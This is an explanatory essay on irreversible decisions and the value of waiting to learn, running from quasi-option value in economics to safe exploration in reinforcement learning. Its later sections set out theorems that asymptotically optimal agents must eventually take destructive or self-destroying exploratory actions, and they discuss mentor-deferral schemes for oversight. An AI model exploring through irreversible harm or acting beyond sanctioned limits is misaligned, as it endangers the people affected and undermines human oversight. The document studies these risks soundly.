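Real equipment uses far more energy than Landauer's limit. If a 5-watt drive needs 28 hours to overwrite 20 terabytes, it uses about half a million joules, or 0.14 kilowatt-hours. Leaving the same drive on for a year to keep the records uses about 44 kilowatt-hours, much more than erasing them. Landauer's limit matters in practice only to an agent that computes close to the physical minimum, such as the civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues imagine.

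The minimum doesn't apply to a spare copy, even in principle. A reversible computer could use one copy of a file to reset the other without losing any information, so it wouldn't have to give off that heat. Erasing the only copy does lose information. For the station, the electricity to overwrite all 70 terabytes of old records would cost around ten cents, but the records are worth 50 points, as much as $50,000 of gauge repairs.

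## When destroying something rules out learning from it later

The station had looked at the records it was thinking of erasing, so it could estimate what each group was worth. It can't do that for things nobody has studied. Suppose its spare room holds an old paper archive that nobody has catalogued. The agent could pulp the paper and fill the room with computers, but it would then never find out what the archive contained. If it keeps the paper for a year, an archivist will have time to read it.

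In 1974, economists showed that an agent undervalues waiting if it estimates what the archive is worth on average, compares that with the value of the computers, and chooses whichever is worth more.

### The irreversibility effect

*Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about the development of wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both steps are irreversible, and better information about what they would destroy may arrive later. An agent that replaces every uncertain value with its average will take such steps too often, even if it isn't averse to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

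New information is useful only to an agent that can still act on it. An agent that preserves the forest and later learns that the forest is worth little can still build the road, but if it has already built the road, it can't act on what it learns. An agent that relies on an average worked out today ignores this difference, because it assumes that it will do the same thing next year whatever it learns.

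Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the result for land that the agent can develop this period or next. They assume that development is permanent and that the agent knows this period's benefits but not next period's. The agent learns next period's benefits before its second decision, whether or not it has developed any land. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it.

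Like Good's theorem, the proof relies on the fact that choosing after the news is, on average, at least as good as choosing before it. The prospect of news can therefore raise the value of preserving the land but never lower it, and it doesn't change the value of developing it. An agent that would have preserved the land without expecting news should still preserve it, and some agents that would have developed it should now wait.

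In a partly hypothetical example, Fisher and Hanemann consider a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and comes back every year without replanting. Plant breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, but only if its habitat survives. On their assumptions, developing the land has expected future benefits of $3.111 billion, and preserving it has $0.763 billion. Without new information, the agent would expect to develop next period anyway, so starting now gains it only this period's extra benefit. The chance to learn about the plant first is worth $0.328 billion. The agent should therefore develop now only if this period's benefits from development exceed those from preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

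### Traeger's two-period model

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of learning from the value of simply being able to act later. In each of two periods, the agent either preserves something (x = 0) or destroys it (x = 1). If x₁ = 1, then x₂ must also be 1. The agent's utility is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ is a fact the agent learns between the periods. At the station, θ is whether the archive is useful.

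An agent can value preservation in the first period in three ways:

V_never(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

V_later(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

V_learn(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

where max picks the best x₂. In the first line the agent assumes that it must destroy the archive now or never. In the second it realises that it could also do so next year, but expects no news. In the third it expects to learn θ and then choose. Destroying the archive now has the same value in all three cases, V(1), because it leaves nothing to decide.

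Traeger then defines

net present value: NPV = V(1) − V_never(0)

simple option value: SOV = V_later(0) − V_never(0)

quasi-option value: QOV = V_learn(0) − V_later(0).

NPV is the ordinary comparison of expected benefits. SOV is what the agent gains from being able to act next year without having learned anything. QOV is what learning adds, given that the agent has preserved the thing until then. The agent should act now only if

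NPV > QOV + SOV.

The rule follows from the definitions. QOV and SOV add up to V_learn(0) − V_never(0), so the inequality holds exactly when V(1) is greater than V_learn(0).

Suppose computers in the spare room would be worth 10 points in each of two years. If the agent keeps the archive, it gains nothing this year. By next year the archivist will have found that the archive is worth either 40 points, with probability p, or nothing. If it is worth nothing, the agent can still replace it with computers and gain 10 points that year.

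| | p = 0.35 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now, V(1) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep for good, V_never(0) | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Keep, then choose without news, V_later(0) | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Keep, then choose after the news, V_learn(0) | 20.5 | 19 | 13 |
| NPV | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| SOV | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| QOV | 6.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Best choice | Wait | Replace | Replace |

At p = 0.35, NPV is 6 and QOV is 6.5, so the agent should wait, although an agent that looked only at NPV would destroy the archive. At p = 0.30, NPV is 8 and QOV is 7, so the agent should replace the archive now. SOV is zero in both cases because, without news, the agent would still prefer the archive to the computers next year. At p = 0.10, it would prefer the computers, so being able to switch next year is worth something even if the agent learns nothing.

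Keeping the archive for a year is worth 40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p, which exceeds 20 when p is above one third. An agent following the naive rule keeps the archive only if 40p exceeds 20, which requires p to be above one half. It therefore destroys an archive it should have kept when p is between one third and one half.

Quasi-option value (QOV) measures how much learning would add if the agent waited, which may be a lot even when waiting is a mistake. It is larger at p = 0.30 than at p = 0.35, although waiting is the better choice only at 0.35. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say the economist A. Myrick Freeman confused QOV with the net benefit of preserving. Unlike QOV, the net benefit can be negative. At p = 0.30 the net benefit of waiting is −1, even though QOV is 7.

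They also describe QOV as a shadow tax that corrects the choice of an agent that ignores the value of learning later. At p = 0.35, a tax of 6.5 lowers the value of replacing the archive from 20 to 13.5. The agent values the archive at 14, so it keeps it. At p = 0.30, a tax of 7 lowers the value of replacing the archive to 13, but the agent values the archive at only 12, so it still replaces it. An agent that has already included learning in the archive's value, which gives 20.5 at p = 0.35, shouldn't also apply the tax, because that would count the value of learning twice.

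### How much the case for waiting depends on the news

At p = 0.35, waiting scores only half a point higher than replacing, so small changes to the example can reverse the choice. For instance, if the archivist's time is worth more than half a point, the agent should replace the archive now.

The archivist might also be wrong. If his verdict is correct with probability q, whether or not the archive is useful, waiting is worth 3.5 + 17q at p = 0.35. This exceeds 20 only if he is right more than 97% of the time. At p = 0.45 he needs to be right only 82% of the time, because the archive is more likely to be useful. Quasi-option value is a reason to keep something only if the agent has a real prospect of learning whether it is useful, accurately enough to change what it does, though some people invoke it to defend anything that might one day prove useful.

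The choice also depends on the agent's patience. If it values a point next year less than about 95% as much as a point this year, the lost year of computing outweighs the chance to learn.

Waiting can also be irreversible. The computers may be on sale only this year, or a flood may come before the station has installed them. At p = 0.35, the agent should wait only if it is more than about 92% sure it can still get the computers next year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar point about climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting for better science, but warming may also be irreversible, which favours acting early. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that when irreversibility is possible in both directions, it may raise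 or lower the best initial investment.

The original proofs also don't cover every choice of how much to destroy. Suppose a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If machines and workers are poor substitutes, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, even though it can't resell them, because more machines let it make better use of extra workers if the price is high. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this is only an apparent exception, because the firm with the fewest machines isn't necessarily the most flexible. They accept two exceptions but think them unlikely to matter much in practice. An agent that could clear part of the archive should therefore compare the actual plans rather than assume that the prospect of learning more always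 favours clearing less.

Few studies have estimated how large quasi-option value is for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, they would want compensation of over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The survey was small, and it measured how much people value waiting, which may differ from how much they would gain by it.

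### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure for business investments. In Traeger's terms it is

DPOV = max{V(1), V_learn(0)} − max{V(1), V_never(0)}.

The Dixit-Pindyck value is how much better off the agent is when it can wait and learn than when it must choose now or never. At p = 0.35, the best plan with learning is worth 20.5 and the best now-or-never plan is worth 20, so the value is 0.5. At p = 0.30, it is zero, because the agent would replace the archive now in either case. The corresponding quasi-option values were 6.5 and 7.

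If this measure is positive, the agent should wait. If it is zero, the agent can go by the sign of NPV. Traeger considers this rule more straightforward, but finds QOV and SOV more useful for understanding what the agent gains by waiting.

The two measures of the archivist's value also apply at different times. Before the agent decides what to do with the archive, it should give up at most half a point to have it read, because it could instead replace the archive and get 20 points. Once it has kept the archive for the year, it can no longer get those 20 points, and a reading is worth up to 6.5.

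*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares the measures using Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that makes one widget a year. The factory costs $1,600 to build. A widget sells for $200 now, but from next year it will sell for either $100 or $300 forever, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has an NPV of $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, $173.

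Waiting a year and then building regardless of the price is worth $545, so SOV is $545 and QOV is $773 − $545, or about $227 using unrounded figures. A firm that compared its $600 NPV with QOV alone would build now, but SOV and QOV together come to $773, so it should wait. The paper concludes that QOV has only limited use in applied work. That seems right if the firm only wants to know whether to build, but an agent deciding how much to spend on research needs to know what the research would add.

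Sources also use the term "quasi-option value" for different quantities. The OECD chapter defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of developing or of preserving forever, whichever is larger. For the archive at p = 0.35, this gives 0.5, the same as the Dixit-Pindyck value. If the agent used 0.5 instead of 6.5 in Traeger's rule, it would wrongly destroy the archive.

### Copying before destroying

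The agent may be able to keep some of the archive's value without keeping the archive. Suppose it can make a copy that costs c points and preserves a fraction f of the value. If it copies the archive and then replaces it, it gets 20 points from the computers and, at p = 0.35, an expected 0.35 × 40f = 14f from the copy. This beats waiting when

20 + 14f − c > 20.5, or 14f − c > 0.5.

For instance, the scans might take up 3 terabytes, displacing other data worth about 2 points at the shadow price of storage, and require staff time worth another 2 points. Then c = 4, and the agent should copy and replace if the scans preserve more than 32% of the archive's value. If they preserve half, copying and replacing is worth 23 points, compared with 20.5 for waiting.

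Making a poor copy before replacing the archive may be better than replacing it without a copy, but still worse than waiting. If c = 1 and f = 0.1, copying and replacing is worth 20.4, compared with 20 for replacing without a copy and 20.5 for waiting. At p = 0.30, where the agent would replace the archive anyway, it should make a copy first whenever 12f is greater than c.

Estimating f is hard because the agent doesn't yet know what would make the archive valuable. Scans preserve the text, but the archive might instead matter for the pollen trapped between its pages, which shows what plants once grew along the river and would be lost. If the archive turns out to be worth 40 points, there might be a 75% chance that the text is the reason and a 25% chance that the pollen is. Then f is 0.75, even if the scans capture every word. The agent could raise f by also saving a box of unopened volumes,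 which would need much less room than the whole archive.

The agent might also be able to restore what it destroyed. Suppose other offices hold duplicates of the papers, scattered among their files, and the station could reassemble the archive for R points. Suppose too that, whatever the station does, research elsewhere will show whether archives like this one are useful. At p = 0.35, the agent should replace the archive now if R is below about 28.6. Replacement would be reversible in this case, but undoing it would take R points. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treats flexibility as a matter of degree: one position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost, the agent can reach more new positions from it.

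The silt under the disused mill would be harder to replace. The agent could photograph the layers and store a few drill cores, but nobody can recreate the floods that deposited the silt. Researchers with later instruments might also need larger samples, or samples from parts of the floor where nobody drilled.

### When only the irreversible step teaches anything

The cases so far assume that new information arrives whether or not the agent acts. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered a case in which the agent learns only by starting the development. An agent that waits will then know no more next year than it does now, so the prospect of learning becomes a reason to act. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, made the same point independently.

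Suppose the silt hides the mill's lower walls, and there is a 40% chance that they are sound. If they are sound, a fully cleared mill will be worth 30 points next year. If they are weak, the station will have to shore up whatever it has uncovered, and will lose 30 points if it has cleared the whole mill. Cleared space can't be used until next year. Clearing everything at once has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6, so if the agent can't learn more about the walls, it should leave the mill alone.

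But suppose that clearing a tenth of the mill would reveal the state of all the walls. If they are sound, the agent can clear the rest next year and get 30 points. If they are weak, it can stop and lose only 3. The expected value is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 3 = 10.2, so the agent should start digging, even though it can never put the silt back. It should also subtract from the 10.2 the value of whatever it might have learned from the silt it removes.

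In their 1985 reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann agreed that if the agent can learn only by developing, it has a stronger case for some development. But they asked whether development is the only way to learn, and how much of it the agent would need.

Their answer to the first question depends on what the agent is unsure about. An oil company that doesn't know whether there is oil off the coast of California is unsure about the benefits of development, and it probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out. Fisher and Hanemann think that most decisions about preservation involve uncertainty about what development would destroy, such as the medicinal properties of a plant. People usually learn about that through separate research, which requires the plant to survive. So digging might be the natural way to learn about the mill's walls, but learning the value of the silt takes laboratory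 research.

The agent may be able to check even the walls without digging. If an engineer could examine them by radar from above the floor, the agent could wait for the results and clear the mill only if the walls were sound. This plan has an expected value of 12 points before paying the engineer. The survey is better than the trial dig if it costs less than 1.8 points, without counting the value of the silt it would save.

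The answer to the second question determines how strong the case for acting is. If the agent must clear a fraction d of the mill to learn about the walls, the plan is worth 12 − 18d, which is positive only when d is below two thirds. If the agent had to clear the whole mill, it would learn about the walls too late to affect any decision, and the plan would be worth −6 again. Freeman assumed that any development would provide the information. If that were true of the mill, the agent should make the smallest possible hole.

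Research sometimes destroys a little of what it is meant to preserve. Drilling a core from silt destroys some of the silt, and opening brittle books damages them. The agent can treat such damage as a small irreversible step that teaches it about the rest, and should compare the damage with what it expects to learn.

### The informational preservation principle

Nero proposes a much stronger principle in *An informational preservation framework for decision making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. The post starts from the idea that nobody can fully determine the future value of information. Nero defines information as a system's capacity to generate distinct future trajectories. The framework's single axiom is that preserving possibilities "weakly dominates" eliminating them under radical uncertainty about the value of those trajectories.

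In decision theory, one option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Keeping the archive doesn't weakly dominate destroying it. If the archive turns out to be useful, an agent that kept it gets 40 points instead of 20, but if it turns out to be worthless, the agent gets 10 instead of 20 because it lost a year of computing. Whether keeping it is the better choice depends on p.

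The axiom would hold for the archive if the agent had another room for the computers and could store the paper at no cost. It could then run the computers in both years and still use whatever the archivist found. But preservation must have no downside of any kind, including risk. If a laboratory keeps a sample of a dangerous virus, someone might steal it, even if the freezer costs nothing to run.

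For preservation to dominate, it must also close off no other possibility. If the station keeps the archive, it gives up everything else it could have done with the computers this year, including research it might never get another chance to do. Nero's framework allows for trade-offs by comparing how much each choice affects the range of future trajectories. But once the agent has to compare what it preserves with what it gives up, it can no longer rely on dominance. It needs to know how much the different futures matter, which it can't learn by counting them. A thousand ways of arranging useless papers are a thousand distinct futures, but together they could be worth less to the station than one accurate flood warning.

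The same problem arises with Graham-Tomasi's definition, under which one act preserves more options than another if the choices available after it always include all those available after the other. Keeping the archive preserves more options than replacing it, because an agent that keeps it now can still choose next year between the archive and computers, while one that replaces it will have only the computers. Even so, at p = 0.30 the agent should replace the archive now, because the extra option is worth less than the year of computing it would lose by waiting.

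Nero might reply that p = 0.30 isn't radical uncertainty, because the agent has a definite probability. But taking away the probability doesn't restore dominance, since the two outcomes remain the same. The agent then needs another rule for choosing, and different rules lead to different choices. Under gamma-maximin, the agent picks the option whose worst expected result is highest. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected result is 10 for keeping the archive and 20 for replacing it, so the agent destroys the archive. Under minimax regret, the agent limits how far it could fall short of the best choice. The shortfall is 10 if it keeps a worthless archive and 20 if it destroys a useful one, so it keeps the archive.

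Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result supports preservation less strongly, but it does not require such an axiom. If new information will arrive whether or not the agent acts, an agent that expects to use that information should value preservation at least as much as one that ignores it. How much more depends on what the agent could learn and what it could still do in response.

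## Exploring when mistakes cannot be undone

At the mill, the agent could finish a survey before deciding what to clear, but it can't always separate learning from acting. Suppose the station takes over an old sluice gate upstream of the town. The markings on its wheel have worn off, and nobody remembers how far each turn moves the gate, or in which direction. The agent has to learn what the wheel does by watching the river level as it operates the gate, and a bad enough turn could flood the town.

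### Controlling a system while testing it

The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum analysed this problem in 1960 and called it dual control. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), he pointed out that a good controller needs both probing, to find out how the system works, and caution, to keep it stable. These conflict because larger control inputs teach the agent more but also carry more risk.

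Many controllers adapt to what they have already observed. A dual controller also plans for what it will observe later, and *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates this with what machine-learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent still estimates the value of information, but now for every action. In principle, it can find the best plan by working backwards from its last decision, but the calculation is usually too large to carry out.

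Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a small version. A controller had two steps in which to keep a quantity x near zero, using a setting u that it chose each time:

new x = 0.7 × old x + b × u + 3.5 + noise.

At the station, x would be the height of the river above its target and u the turn of the wheel. The only unknown was b, the effect of turning the wheel. The penalty rose with the squares of both x and u.

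In one case, the controller's best estimate of b was zero, because the wheel was as likely to raise the river as to lower it. Four control methods therefore left the wheel alone in the first step, setting u to zero. The level doesn't depend on b when u is zero, so they learned nothing about the wheel and left it alone in the second step too. Their average cost was 24.10. A method that accounted for the value of later observations set u to 2.40, and its average cost was 18.70. That setting was too high, since the best first setting was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

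In another case, the controller had a better estimate of b, and caution mattered more. A method that treated its estimate as certain chose a setting of 2.53, when the best setting was 1.63. The result is harder to predict when the agent makes a large change using a gate it barely understands.

In these simulations, a poor first setting raised the cost, but the controller could always try another because none of its settings would break the gate.

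### Why guarantees usually assume recoverable mistakes

Reinforcement learning researchers call this conflict the exploration-exploitation trade-off. An agent explores when it tries something in order to learn, and exploits when it does what currently looks best. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that many leading algorithms assume an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. No mistake is permanent in such an environment, so the agent can try everything.

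Researchers often measure an agent by its regret, which is the total reward it would have earned by following the best policy from the start, minus what it actually earned. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites a bound for ergodic environments. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

d · S · √(A · t)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and t the number of steps. The diameter d is how many steps a policy needs on average to get from one state to any other. If the agent runs 100 times as long, the bound on its total regret rises only tenfold, so the bound on its average loss per step falls to a tenth. But if the agent can enter a state and never leave, d is infinite and the bound is useless.

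A better algorithm wouldn't solve this. Suppose the station must open one of two identical gates. Opening one carries floodwater safely around the town, and opening the other destroys an embankment that nobody can rebuild. If the agent tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of losing points every day from then on, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. If it could undo a wrong choice, it would lose only one day's points before switching to the other gate.

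The chance of recovery also affects which experiments are worth making. Suppose an agent's present plan earns 0.6 points a day. An untested plan would earn 0.9 a day if it works and nothing if it fails, and the agent values each day 99% as much as the day before. If it can return to the old plan after one day, it should try the new one whenever the chance of success is above about 2%. If it can never return, the chance must be above 67%. The threshold is higher still if the agent expects to learn about the new plan without trying it, because waiting would then let it make a better-informed choice, a benefit called quasi-option value.

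### An agent that must keep trying everything

Low regret is too much to ask when traps exist, so theorists have looked for a weaker standard. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Let hₜ be everything the agent has done and seen before step t. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

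where V^π is the expected discounted reward of its policy from that point and V* is that of the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so do these values. The condition must hold in every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over the agent's life shrink to zero. Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent can keep returning to the worse lever for long periods, as long as the share of its life spent on that lever approaches zero.

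An agent can fall into a trap and still meet both standards. Once the embankment has gone, an agent that does the best it can in the flooded valley counts as optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that an agent could even achieve weak optimality by walking into a trap where the best policy is easy to find.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is demanding enough to be fatal. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may sometimes receive the highest reward, but it can't secure close to that reward for nearly all of the future it cares about.

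Suppose the agent has opened every gate at once 50 times, always at low water, and will never do so again, although low water keeps returning. Suppose also that a second river behaves just like the real one until the agent opens every gate at once a 51st time, and that from then on every reward is the highest possible. If a program can describe the real river, a program can also describe this one, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.

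The agent never makes a 51st attempt, so it would have the same experiences on both rivers. On the second river, it could get a value of 1 at every low water by opening the gates, but the value of what it actually does stays below 1. Because this gap never closes, the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. To keep its guarantee, it must open the gates a 51st time. By the same argument, it must then open them a 52nd time, and so on without end.

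Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. It covers any computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one such plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival is at most about 5% after 300 attempts, about 0.004% after 1,000, and zero over infinitely many.

The theorem therefore implies that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer has a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. Weakly optimal agents have a slightly weaker guarantee that either the event happens or such opportunities stop taking up a lasting share of the agent's time.

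If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent must have lost a great deal of ability if it has no means of destroying itself. They note that even a pen gives a person the means, as staff at mental hospitals know.

The proof holds whatever the event is, whether clearing the mill, pulping the archive or overwriting the last copy of the 1961 gauge readings. An asymptotically optimal agent that kept having the opportunity would eventually do each of these things, even with plenty of space and money, because it could never rule out that the next attempt would bring lasting rewards.

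### How three such agents decide when to explore

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq each achieve some form of asymptotic optimality. All three keep a probability for each environment they might be in and update it by Bayes' rule, but they explore differently.

A Thompson sampling agent picks one possible environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were certain of being there. Suppose the station assigns a 70% probability to the hypothesis that turning the wheel clockwise opens the gate. Each month it has a 70% chance of acting on that hypothesis and a 30% chance of acting on the opposite one, until its observations change the odds. It doesn't separately calculate what it could learn. If it gives any probability to a river where opening every gate is best, it will sometimes open every gate.

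Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain over a period that covers nearly all the weight it gives to future reward. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole period gathering information, as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls over time, so eventually even a small expected gain in information is enough to make it explore. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

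Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At every step, Inq considers investigations of every length, including ones it could have begun earlier. It takes the next action of an m-step investigation that began k steps ago with probability

ρ(m, k) = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · V_IG(m, k)}

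where V_IG is the expected information gain of the most informative investigation of that length, and η sets how strongly Inq responds to it. With the remaining probability, it maximises expected reward.

The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits the probability of a one-step investigation to 1/2 and that of each action in a two-step investigation to 1/12. Inq doesn't commit to finishing an investigation, so it normally has to select a two-step investigation twice to complete it, which has a probability of at most 1/144. Long investigations are therefore rare, but any investigation expected to yield information has some chance of being completed.

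Inq starts with finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls towards zero. It can still explore infinitely often, just as an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less but never stops permanently. Inq was the first agent proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

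BayesExp and Inq choose investigations based only on how much they would learn. The chance of destroying the embankment doesn't count against an experiment, and may count in its favour if the agent is very unsure what would happen. The Try Everything Lemma holds for all three agents even if No Heaven is false.

### Agents that stop exploring

An agent could instead explore only when it expects to gain reward by doing so. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, does this by giving some probability to every computable environment and choosing the actions with the highest expected reward.

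Cohen and colleagues show how such an agent can stop exploring. Suppose a familiar action always earns 1/2, while a new action earns 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that this day has already come and a 50% chance that it never will, and it values each day 90% as much as the one before. Trying the new action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore.

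If the new action fails on day 100, however, the agent becomes about 99% sure that it will never work. Trying it again on a later day would be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stays with the familiar action. There is still about a 1% chance that the new action would eventually double the agent's reward forever, but the agent will never find out. AIXI is therefore not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable given what happens to agents that are.

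Leike and Hutter describe a much worse case, in which the agent starts with beliefs that stop it from trying anything new. Take any computable policy and call it the custom. The agent believes that the world will probably behave normally as long as it follows the custom, but that any departure will reduce its reward to zero forever. They call this a dogmatic prior, and they build it by mixing two environments:

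½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ξ is an ordinary mixture of all computable environments, and ν is identical to ξ until the agent departs from the custom, and punishes it forever afterwards. The prior weights needn't add up to 1.

With ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%, to being punished if it departs from the custom. Departing is then worth at most 0.091, because the agent expects to earn anything only in the other 9% of cases. If it expects more than 0.1 from the custom, it should never depart. It will stay with a custom worth 0.2 even if a different policy would earn 0.9.

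The agent's belief in the punishment stays at 91% however long it follows the custom, because both environments would produce the same observations. Meanwhile, its forecasts of what happens when it follows the custom become more accurate. The station might follow an old rule never to open the east gate, forecast the river perfectly for a century, and still have no evidence about what opening the gate does.

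A dogmatic prior can keep an agent following any policy that yields some reward. In a task that rewards the agent for predicting a string of zeros and ones, that policy might get only every third digit right. The agent would then score one-third, while random guessing would score one-half.

Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural and constructed them to show how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior. An important exception they give is that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if every environment it considers is an ergodic Markov decision process and it becomes more and more farsighted. Permanent punishment is impossible in these environments, so the agent can't believe in it.

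### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies only to agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment, so it doesn't show that curiosity in general destroys an agent. An agent without that guarantee can explore for a while and then stop, as in the example with the familiar action, or refuse experiments that seem too dangerous. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height. He never tried it, which meant forgoing the guarantee.

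The theorem also doesn't determine how soon destruction will come. Suppose an agent runs a dangerous experiment with probability 1/t on day t, and each experiment has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but its chance of surviving a million days, or about 2,700 years, is 87%. That chance falls to 50% only after about 7 × 10²⁹ days.

If the agent ran the experiment with probability 1/t² instead, it would have a 98% chance of surviving forever. But it would lose its guarantee, because the lemma requires infinitely many experiments and the agent would run only one or two on average. The difference between these two agents would hardly matter to a town that needs a working flood forecast for the next fifty years.

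The theorem may also not apply to an agent that can rule out some environments. The proof assumes that the agent considers it possible for the river to start giving endless rewards after the 51st attempt. A station that knew enough hydraulics to give that river a probability of zero could stop after 50 attempts and still be asymptotically optimal in every environment it considered possible, though it would be relying on its hydraulics being right.

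An agent without the guarantee can still be unsafe. It could break the embankment with a single experiment, or follow a plan that looks safe but isn't. The theorem rules out the guarantee as a standard for dangerous environments, but it doesn't provide a replacement.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the action. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that people trust. At the station, it might be a retired gatekeeper who keeps the river at a safe level but doesn't know the best way to operate the gate.

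Mentee keeps beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy. It defers with probability

β = Σₘ Σₖ [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) · V_IG(m, k)}

where m is the length of a period under the mentor, k is how many steps ago that period could have begun, and V_IG is the information Mentee would expect to gain from it. The sums run over every length m and over k from 0 to m − 1. If η is 0.1 and one step under the mentor would provide 2 bits, the one-step term adds ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability of deferring.

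Cohen and colleagues prove that β falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor:

lim inf (V^Mentee − V^mentor) ≥ 0, with probability 1.

The first result holds because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately what would happen under the mentor and under its own plan. If it were doing worse than the mentor, it would notice and change its plan. The proofs assume that Mentee doesn't become more and more farsighted, and that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those it considers.

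An agent that always deferred would also match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better, as Mentee can. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

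Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, because it could work out how to return to a dispenser after the mentor had wandered past it. It deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

The experiment shows that a mentor who is poor at a task can still be a good guide to its dangers. But this mentor knew where every trap was. A gatekeeper who had forgotten about a weak embankment might lead the agent to it, and the guarantee would still hold, because it only compares the agent with the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper were too cautious, the guarantee would be very weak.

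Mentee's own actions can also be dangerous. It chooses them to maximise expected reward, so while exploiting it could generalise wrongly from what it has seen and enter a trap. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is as safe as its mentor.

They considered letting the mentor veto the agent's actions instead, which interferes less with an agent that is already doing well. They would prefer this if the mentor could reliably recognise danger. But in a complex environment, a mentor may have avoided a dangerous sequence of actions only because it was unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. For example, the gatekeeper may never have turned three wheels at once and may not know what would happen if he did.

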